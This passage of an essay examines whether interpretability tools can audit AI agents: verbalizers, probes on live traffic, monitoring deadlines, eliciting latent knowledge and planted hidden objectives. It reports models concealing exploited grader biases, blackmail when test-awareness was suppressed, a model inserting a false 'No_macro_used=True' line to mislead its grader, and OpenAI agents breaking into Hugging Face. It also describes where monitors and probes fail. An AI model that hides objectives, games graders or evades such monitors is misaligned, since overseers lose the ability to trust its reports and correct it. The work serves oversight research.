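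With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7%, that second result is barely distinguishable from chance. Denamganaï tested a single autoencoder for a small open model, and had to assume that the verbalizer's original text was true. But the judge could compare each text with the real activation, which no human can do. The claims were also about the conversation, so anyone could check them. It is unknown whether claims about plans would do better or worse. An auditor of the payments agent needs to know whether "plans to mention the forgery in the summary" or "plans to omit the forgery from the summary" is right, and the two texts differ very little.

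Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interventions answer part of the objection. In the most telling one, they told Opus 4.6 in a line of code that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. The verbalizer produced text stating that even numbers were rewarded. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in that text and applied the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did before the edit or after a random change. Unlike the mouse edit, this edit didn't contain the new answer, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

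Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but reply that it might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way. They also point out that the test was the steering, not the reconstruction score. Both points seem right to me, but the second supports using autoencoders with care, since it means that an auditor can test the text's claims. The result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

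The auditing results are a more practical defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that grades its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved as it did. Without seeing the training data, agents with an autoencoder could do this, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data, though these agents mostly searched data from the later stages. It didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because an ordinary search of that data found the documents about the invented study almost at once.

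These results show that the text can be useful even if not every sentence is reliable. They are weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. When given an activation about chocolate, it could have made the connection to known biases from what it had already learned. That would still help an auditor find the cause, but it would not show what the model was thinking at that moment.

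Another tool, the Jacobian lens, now provides some evidence of evaluation awareness. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone, and the lens lists "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the emails. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. So a state connected with artificiality affects how a model behaves in a test, whether or not that state is a belief that it is being tested. An auditor may not need to settle that question to judge whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to normal use, but would need to settle it to judge whether a model is deliberately deceiving its testers.

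Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that a verbalizer's output can't always be checked against outside evidence. Researchers could confirm the Russian hypothesis by finding the training examples, and they knew what the model with 47 biases was hiding because other researchers had put it there. An auditor looking for a hidden plan in an ordinary model would have no such evidence. The auditor would have to turn the verbalizer's sentence into a prediction about what the model will do when its state changes, and test that.

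### Whether models can report their own states

A verbalizer is a copy of the subject with extra training. The subject may be able to report some of its states without that training. Researchers can test this with concept injection, in which they add a known concept to the subject's activations and ask it what it notices.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a version of this experiment in which researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought and asked it to name the thought. While the model was reading the question, they added the lens direction for a concept, such as "lightning". The model named the injected concept in most trials. It didn't output the word earlier in its answer, so the injection had made the concept available to report without simply forcing the model to produce the word.

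The researchers also split representations of concepts into the J-space part and the remainder. Injecting the J-space part led to reports nearly as often as injecting the lens direction itself. The remainder, which made up about 93% of the variation, produced few reports even at several times the strength. The results were similar when the model silently chose a sport and the researchers swapped in another before it answered. In tasks of this kind, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

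But a model can report an injected thought without detecting one. When the researchers injected nothing and started the model's reply with a claim that it had noticed a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The model may have made this up, or it may have been reporting something that was there, since "elephant" was also near the top of the lens's list while the model was reading the question. The answer alone wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right.

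Models can also put concepts into the J-space on request. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens listed "orange" during the copying. When they told models to ignore a subject, the subject still appeared more often than if they had never mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. So a concept may be in the J-space only because somebody mentioned it.

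All these experiments are about what a model is representing. A model's reports of how it reached an answer seem to be less accurate. Dehaene and colleagues point to earlier work from the same team at Anthropic, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did so. People also misreport their reasons. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. An honest payments agent might correctly report that it was thinking about a forgery and still be wrong about why it paid the invoice.

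## How fast and how cheap a reading must be

A description of the payments agent's plan helps the employer only if it arrives in time. The deadline depends on what the employer wants to prevent, and people who say a method works in real time can mean any of three deadlines.

### Three deadlines

The token deadline falls before the model produces its next token. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the reader has 20 milliseconds. This deadline matters when the text itself is harmful, such as when a chatbot streams instructions for making a weapon to a user's screen. It also matters for changing the model's course mid-thought, because each token builds on the ones before it. If an operator shows users the text a second late, the reader can see 50 more tokens before the user does.

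The action deadline falls before the model's output affects anything outside the model. To pay the forged invoice, the payments agent must write a command to the bank's software. If the command is 40 tokens long, writing it takes 0.8 seconds, but no money moves until the software carries it out. A reader that needs ten seconds can still stop the payment if the software holds every command for ten seconds. The same applies to sending emails, deleting files and running code. The operator can make this deadline almost as late as they like, but a later deadline slows the agent's work.

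The episode deadline falls before the end of the whole task, which may take minutes or weeks. The agent plans to leave the forgery out of its daily summary, so a reader that discovers the plan at four o'clock may be too late to stop the payment but can still correct the summary at five. Some plans can't be seen earlier. An attacker might ask a chatbot twenty questions that each look harmless, and their purpose is clear only from the whole series.

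Other work doesn't have to be done while the model is running. For example, the researchers who traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data could take as long as they liked.

### What one second of thinking costs to read

Take a model with 27 billion weights, 62 layers and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide, which is about the size of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. If each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the residual stream alone produces

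62 layers × 5,376 numbers × 2 bytes × 50 tokens = 33 million bytes a second

That is 33 megabytes a second, or 120 gigabytes an hour. The text the model writes in the same second takes up about 200 bytes. An ordinary disk can keep up with one conversation, but a company running 10,000 conversations at once would have to store 333 gigabytes every second.

The company can keep only the text and recompute the activations if somebody becomes suspicious, because the same tokens produce the same activations. This is much faster than the original run, since a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors.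 At that rate, a day's output from an agent writing 50 tokens a second would take about five minutes. Saving the activations is still a burden, since those for three billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes after compression, for that single layer. Recomputing works for the episode deadline, but it can't help with the token deadline because the text doesn't exist yet.

Interpreting the numbers can take far more computation than recording them. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 54 billion for this model. A probe on one layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each of 5,376 numbers. The table compares several readers, assuming a dictionary of 100,000 entries for the sparse autoencoder and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for the logit lens.

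| Reader | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 11,000 | one five-millionth |
| Probe on all 62 layers | 670,000 | one eighty-thousandth |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | 1.1 billion | 2% |
| Logit lens on one layer | 2.8 billion | 5% |
| Natural language autoencoder on one layer | 27 trillion | 500 times |

The last figure is so high because the verbalizer is a copy of the model it reads, and it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. At 50 tokens a second, it needs ten seconds to describe one activation, and by then the subject has written 500 more tokens. A company could pay to run 500 verbalizers in parallel and keep up with the flow, but each description would still arrive ten seconds late and miss the token deadline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about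 ten thousand tokens, a length the example model reaches in under three and a half minutes.

Describing one token in 500 would take only about as much compute as running the model, but it could miss what matters. Suppose the payments agent thinks about hiding the forgery during 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response. A random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰). Even describing a nearby token may not be enough. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's text showed no sign of this suspicion even at the tokens next to the remark. A probe that takes little compute could choose which tokens to describe, but only if somebody already knows roughly what to look for.

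### Probes on live traffic

By early 2026, researchers at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported running probes on their companies' real traffic. Anthropic's probe looks for conversations in which Claude is helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores every token as Claude writes. One token can score high by accident, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had the probe keep a running average:

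new average = a × this token's score + (1 − a) × old average

If a is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the average exceeds 5, a single score of 8 among zeros doesn't trigger it, because the average rises only to 4 and then falls. Two 8s in a row raise the average to 4 and then to 6, so the alarm goes off at the second token. Averaging prevents many false alarms but delays real ones slightly.

Training a probe to classify unfinished text is also difficult because the training labels apply to whole conversations, and a conversation that ends badly often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

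When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the conversation to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier, then combines the two scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tried this on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system's verdicts don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed 3.5% of the extra computing that Anthropic's previous system had used. People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

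The choice of deadline also affects how to interpret another result from Cunningham and colleagues. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get dangerous information out of a model, their best probe on its own missed roughly 1.4%. But they counted an attack as stopped if the alarm went off at any point in the response, even at the last token, when the user might already have read everything. They acknowledge that this may make the probe look better than it is. The share of attacks it fails to catch before the harmful part of the response could be higher than 1.4%.

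Google's probes check the prompts that users send to Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks, so they can finish before the reply begins. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the cost at less than one ten-thousandth of asking a language model to do the same job. Their main difficulty was long prompts, some close to a million tokens. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. If 100 malicious tokens score +10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

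| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
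| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These rates come from test sets and may differ on live traffic. The selected probe does about as well as a full language model on short attacks and better on long prompts, despite using little compute. It does much worse when the attacker spreads the request over several turns or hides it in a story.

If attacks are rare, even a 0.7% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose a million coding prompts include 100 attacks. The probe would flag about 7,000 harmless prompts and 91 attacks, so just over 1% of its alarms would be right. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors overall than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report another combination that did better than Flash alone at roughly a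 fiftieth of its cost. Both results have wide margins of error.

A large company can afford live access to a model's internal state. But these systems produce only a danger score from it, and the payments agent's employer couldn't learn from that score what the agent planned to do.

It is also possible to record much more than one score. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, saved activations from every layer while models with up to 70 billion weights wrote their answers. They report speeds of about 17 to 28 tokens a second on four graphics processors. For the largest model, an answer of 1,500 tokens fills about 2 gigabytes for each type of activation saved. (The speeds need confirming, because a caption in the paper still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured ones.)

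Desai and colleagues record the activations live, but they use the logit lens to turn them into words only after the model has finished its answer. Waiting makes sense because, in the 27-billion-weight example, applying the lens to all 62 layers takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model. Their method could meet the episode deadline for an agent that works through many answers, but it can't stop an answer halfway through.

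### A display for chatbot users

Anthropic and Google run their probes for their own purposes, and users never see the scores. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) of the MIT Media Lab put similar scores on the user's screen. They found directions for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's activations when it showed each trait with its activations when it showed the opposite. The scores come from the last token of the user's message, so the display can change before the chatbot starts to reply.

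Karny and colleagues tested it on 246 people, who each had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a display in the first. In the second, some still saw no display, some saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait. Afterwards everyone rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the average scores from the activations.

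People with either display came closer to the scores than people without one. The effect was modest (0.36 standard deviations), so the average person with a display did better than roughly 64% of those without. People with the changing chart did better than people with the fixed one by a similar margin. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, and they had not become more accurate.

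The study's weakness is that it measures accuracy against the display's own scores, so someone who copied the chart would do well even if the chart were wrong. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge a whole conversation and couldn't just copy the last reading. That makes copying less likely, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. One participant ignored the changing chart, read the chatbot's supportive replies and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The activation score for empathy had been negative throughout, and Karny and colleagues treat the rating as a mistake, but the participant may have been right about how the chatbot behaved. In a separate check, the scores closely followed the trait levels the researchers had requested in the chatbot's instructions, but this doesn't settle what a low score means when the replies are kind.

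The display was usable because it had six readings and changed only when the user sent a message. The user controlled the pace.

### Why a person can't be the reader

An agent working alone controls its own pace. At 50 tokens a second it writes about 2,200 words a minute, roughly nine times as fast as most people read, so a person would fall behind just reading its text, without looking at any activations. A verbalizer describing every token at one layer would produce about 19,000 words for each second of the agent's work, which would take more than an hour to read. A warning light is easier to follow, but people need about a quarter of a second to react to one, and the agent writes a dozen tokens in that time.

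So no person can meet the token deadline. People can meet the action deadline if actions are held for review and there are few enough of them. For everything else, a program has to do the reading and choose what a person should see. At the rates from Anthropic's trial, the probe would send about 55,000 of every million queries to the classifier, and about 500 would be refused. Reviewing those 500 at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, a day's work for five or six people, and nobody would look at the other 999,500. If the probe missed a tenth of the conversations that mattered, neither the classifier nor the staff would see them.

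The employer then has to trust the program. A linear probe on one layer is a list of 5,376 numbers that produces a single score. The score can be wrong, but a probe can't produce a false account in words, as a verbalizer can. Using another model to check a verbalizer only partly helps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested, another model graded the verbalizer's text. Two of the researchers graded 186 pieces of text by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the model interpreted the text correctly, but it doesn't show whether the text was true.

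A reader can also share the subject's faults. If training has taught the payments agent that leaving a problem out of a summary is harmless, a reader built from the same model may treat it as harmless too and not report the omission. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer may still be honest about states the subject would hide if asked, because the verbalizer's training rewards only good reconstructions. The audit of the Claude model that concealed its 47 biases gives this some support, but researchers built that model for the purpose, and a more capable one might be harder to read.

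Different kinds of reader are less likely to share faults. Cunningham and colleagues compared the verdicts of a probe and two language-model classifiers on attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. All three had learned from similar data, but the probe's verdicts matched the better classifier's less closely than the other classifier's did. Pairing the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. An employer who already has one language model reading the agent would probably gain more from adding a probe than a second language model.

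The reader's owner also needs oversight because, as Karny and colleagues point out, a chatbot company could quietly lower the sycophancy shown on the display to make its product look more truthful. An outside auditor can look for tampering and honest errors by testing the reader on models whose states are already known. People can do this testing because it happens before anyone relies on the reader, so it doesn't have to be done in real time.

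### A week late

An incident in July 2026 shows how much time there can be to catch an attack by AI agents. Agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

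OpenAI has a monitor that checks the reasoning its agents write out, but was not running it on this test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) estimates that the monitor the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was judging its own product with hindsight, but if the estimate is even roughly right, speed was not the obstacle. A reader that took an hour to report, rather than the 20 milliseconds between tokens, would still have been early enough.

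An early alert is also useful only if it leads to action. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen the models reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the test. OpenAI has since said that it is putting much more computing power into monitoring written reasoning to intervene sooner, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. In half an hour, an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 90,000 tokens, enough to make many payments. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which of these quick actions a program may block before a person reviews them.

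## Knowing that nothing important was missed

If a reader reports that the payments agent plans to hide a forgery, the employer can test the report by looking at the invoice, or by removing the state and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. The employer has no specific claim to test when the reader reports nothing. One good piece of evidence can support the claim that a thought was present, but ruling a thought out is a claim about the whole network, including parts the reader never looked at or couldn't put into words. Amodei made much the same point about harmful behaviours in general. Developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't predict such behaviours, and so they "struggle to rule them out".

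A negative report from a reader is stronger evidence the more often the reader finds plans that exist. Suppose that before the audit the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a plan of this kind, and that the reader never raises a false alarm. If the reader finds 60% of such plans, a negative report lowers the chance to about 4%. If it finds 99% of them, a negative report lowers the chance to about 0.1%. A positive report would show that a plan exists even if the reader misses many plans, but the employer needs to know the detection rate to learn anything from a negative one.

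### The decisive one per cent

Variance explained, the usual score for a reconstructed activation, doesn't give that rate. Suppose the agent's activations at the end of each invoice have a total variance of 100. Ordinary properties such as the invoice's language, layout and amount account for 99. The remaining 1 comes from a single slot, which is +1 when the agent plans to leave the invoice out of its summary and −1 when it plans to include it, each half the time.

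One reader recovers all the ordinary matters exactly but always puts zero in the last slot, which records whether the agent plans to hide anything, and it scores 99%. Another always gets the last slot right but recovers only four-fifths of the rest, and it scores about 80%. An employer who chose by score would buy the first reader, even though it can never detect a plan to hide something.

The slot's share of the variance is even smaller when the plan is rare, falling from 1% to about 0.004% if the agent plans to hide one invoice in a thousand. The slot's effect on behaviour needn't shrink, though, because the next layer can multiply its value by a very large weight.

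A stricter score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction is put back into it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time, at a single layer, left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was not apparent from published scores because they counted all increases in loss equally, although going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq added that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a point. Newer dictionaries may do better, but this score is also an average over ordinary text, in which the model is usually not hiding anything.

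### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training a reader to answer the employer's question directly might fail even if the subject knows the answer. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner chooses actions for which the predicted video looks good. Some actions would tamper with a camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent both the theft and the tampering in its internal state. The problem is to extract that knowledge, so people train another network, the reporter, to read the state and answer questions such as "Is the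 diamond in the vault?"

They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge about the diamond into words. The human simulator works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference using two Bayes nets, one for the predictor and one for a human. A Bayes net is a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The translator matches the hidden facts in the predictor's net to those in the human's. The simulator carries over only the observations, then infers the hidden facts as a human would.

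| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, then takes it | the diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The training set consists of cases like the first two, because people can label those. Both reporters get all of them right, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the translator, and more cases of the same kind don't help. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If the photograph fooled people in ten of 10,000 cases, the translator loses marks on those ten and the simulator loses none. Astral Codex Ten points out that even if people make no mistakes, they can't be sure which of the two reporters they will get.

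Better labels would help but might not be enough. With more time, extra cameras and AI assistants, people would notice the photograph, and the simulator would start to fail. But a reporter could learn to simulate a person with all that help, and it would then be wrong only about interference that fools the helped person too. Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when the predictor models tricks that people couldn't see with any amount of help.

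Another remedy is to favour simple reporters, since looking up a fact seems simpler than simulating a person. This could fail if the predictor's concepts are unlike ours. If it represents the vault as patterns of atoms rather than as objects in a room, the rules for finding "the diamond" in those patterns could be very long, and could get longer as predictors became more sophisticated, while the rules for simulating a person would stay about the same length. Favouring fast reporters has a similar weakness, because translating the predictor's concepts into ours may take a lot of computing, and a simulator can save time by reusing what the predictor has already worked out about the scene.

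The Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas. One approach in its *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so we could reward reporters whose answers differ. But an answer can depend on the truth without stating it. A reporter could earn the reward without revealing the theft by saying "yes" when the diamond is safe and "yes, certainly" when it is gone.

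These counterexamples describe what training could produce, and none has been observed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to solve alignment "in the worst case", according to *ARC's first technical report*, so one plausible counterexample is enough for it to reject a proposal. A company choosing between readers it can buy today could reasonably accept a lower standard, but it should still worry about the photograph example, which involves no exotic concepts.

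Activation oracles, which researchers train on questions with known answers, are open to the same problem. A natural language autoencoder avoids part of it, because its main training rewards text from which an activation can be rebuilt, whether or not a person would agree with the text. But it learned its style from another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and somebody still has to decide whether its statements are true. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the conversation, truths about a hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model intends. Anyone can check the first kind against the transcript. Researchers who label claims of the other two kinds as true or false have either solved the problem of the diamond or assumed that it doesn't arise.

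### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can work around the lack of known answers by training a model to have a hidden objective. They then give the model to investigators who don't know the objective and count how many find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with the model mentioned earlier. It was trained on invented documents about biases in the system that grades its answers, and then learned to exploit 47 of those biases in secret. Three of four teams of human investigators found this hidden objective. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

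Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original study. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the grader. Whether agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The successful one read a layer just before the middle, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for the grader's biases. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not that these were errors in a grader. The researchers had used that same depth for their general measurements on three Claude models, so an auditor with an unfamiliar model could easily have picked it and reported that there was no hidden objective.

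The autoencoder also made no significant difference to how many of the 47 behaviours the agents found. It was still useful, mostly because it helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

Sparse autoencoders failed in a different way. In an earlier study with a similar setup, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. So the successful autoencoder may have been mainly an elaborate way to search those documents. In the newer study, an autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a biased grader.

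It is unclear whether these successes would carry over to a secret that nobody planted. The invented documents described the biases in plain English, so the model had words for what it was doing, and the verbalizer could use them. The payments agent might have learned to hide forgeries without ever reading a description of the habit, because its training rewarded batches that finished on time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a related worry, that a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other tools can detect it.

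Tests on planted secrets can also overstate how well a tool will work on a finished model. If developers remove every secret their tools find, the secrets still there when the model goes on sale are the ones those tools miss. A tool could therefore find 90% of planted secrets but almost none of the ones that remain.

At least one reading suggests that the verbalizer can reveal secrets researchers didn't plant. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a programming task and told it not to use macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The verbalizer's text described the line as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the work, a motive the model's own writing never mentioned. The result is encouraging, though anyone reading the script could have seen the false line. Counting the secrets that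 leave no such trace would require a better method than waiting to notice them.

### Shorter proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also use proofs to measure how well a model is understood. They trained very small transformers to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved a minimum accuracy for each one.

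The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If an input has four places, each with 64 possible numbers, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This gives the exact accuracy, even if you don't know how the model works.

Someone who does know can take a shortcut. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Then it may be enough to check that the larger number in each pair attracts more attention by a wide enough margin, which takes only 64², or 4,096, checks, and that the model copies each number correctly. The proof must also show that nothing else in the model can change the answer. We can measure how much the person has understood by how much shorter this proof is than one that tries everything.

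The strength of a proof's guarantee matters as well as its length. A short proof might establish only that a model is right at least 80% of the time when it is actually right 99% of the time. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a stronger guarantee. If the account is wrong, the proof fails or proves very little, so it can't give a false guarantee. Someone who reads a plausible label on a feature has no comparable protection against error.

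The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model's correct answer leads the next best by 20 points, and an explanation leaves 100 small effects unexplained, each able to shift that lead by up to 1 point in either direction. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift will usually be around 10 points, and the answer will usually stay the same. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 effects reduce the lead, by a total of 100 points. Without some account of why that can't happen, the proof can't guarantee the correct answer, even though the model is nearly always right. Gross and colleagues found that such unexplained effects compound as a proof combines approximations of one part after another.

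A large language model has far more parts and leftovers, and its task is hard to state because "never hides a forgery" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of these numbers." A proof that the payments agent includes every forged invoice in its summary would protect the employer, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had ever considered leaving one out. For now, compact proofs are more useful as a standard for what a complete explanation would have to achieve than as an auditing method.

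### Whether to aim at the whole network

Some of the field's leading researchers have stopped aiming at complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for choosing a practical safety problem, measuring progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning how large models behave when they reason at length and act as agents in complicated settings.

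One of Henry's examples shows how a partial method can help. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, some from contrasts as simple as "fictional scenario" against "real scenario", and steered the model away from them. With certain directions, it then misbehaved up to 8 or 9% of the time, while steering along random directions had no such effect. (The previous model had misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.) The researchers learned that zero was too low an estimate without having to explain the rest of the network.

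Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks of interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He thinks a reader that misses a lot is still useful as long as it picks up some signal and its errors don't coincide with those of the other layers. Two readers that each miss 40% of hidden plans will together miss only 16% if their misses are independent. If they miss the same plans, the second adds nothing, and it is hard to tell how much their misses overlap without knowing which plans exist.

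Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), arguing that complex systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms and that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. The comparison supports studying networks at a higher level, but it is less reassuring when the goal is to rule out a plan. A forecaster can ignore single molecules because none of them stores an intention, whereas a single slot with 1% of the variance could determine whether a forgery reaches the summary.

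Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the same month as DeepMind's essay. His argument resembles the case for finding the cause of a software bug. A programmer may get rid of the bug by changing things until it disappears, but one who knows why it happened has much better reason to think it won't return in another form.

Cammarata's claim that most neurons are legible gave the ambitious side another argument in October 2026. He argues, as thezvi reports, that a whole network could be easier to understand than the few parts people care about most. He compares the work to a jigsaw, where each placed piece limits where the others can go. He also suspects that "deception" names many smaller mechanisms, and that a researcher who searched for it as a single thing would miss their details. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*,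 he expects researchers to solve ambitious interpretability by the time people most need it.

Zvi thinks the work is good but doesn't show that a solution is near. Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, has been gloomier, saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

The pragmatic approach has the better record so far, and it may be all an auditor needs to find out that something is present. It can also give the employer an estimated miss rate, but only for kinds of plan that somebody has thought to test. A complete explanation would also cover the kinds nobody has thought of, which is a good reason for some people to keep trying for one. Nobody has come close to producing one for a large model.

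### Where thoughts depart from human ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, was among the sharpest sceptics of Cammarata's essay. His test, from the same month, is whether a reader can predict a model's thoughts where they differ from human ones.

The test is demanding because a program can get a high score on ordinary measures by guessing. Suppose the payments agent has 1,000 thoughts in a day, and 950 of them are what a human clerk would have thought in its place. A program that never looked at the agent's activations and only described what a clerk would think would be right 95% of the time. Its reports would also sound convincing to a human auditor, who would have guessed the same. But it would be wrong about the other 50 thoughts. An auditor most needs a reader for those 50, because people can already anticipate the rest without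 one.

The human simulator in the vault has a similar advantage, because it also does well wherever a person's beliefs are true. To apply Yudkowsky's test, researchers would have to find the unusual thoughts without relying on the reader they are testing. One way is to use the reader to predict behaviour that would surprise people, record the prediction, and then see what the model does.

One of Cammarata's neurons is a small example of what passing might look like. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to some web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" there as well. Few people would have expected a neuron to respond to "pr" even when it was encoded or appeared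 only in translation.

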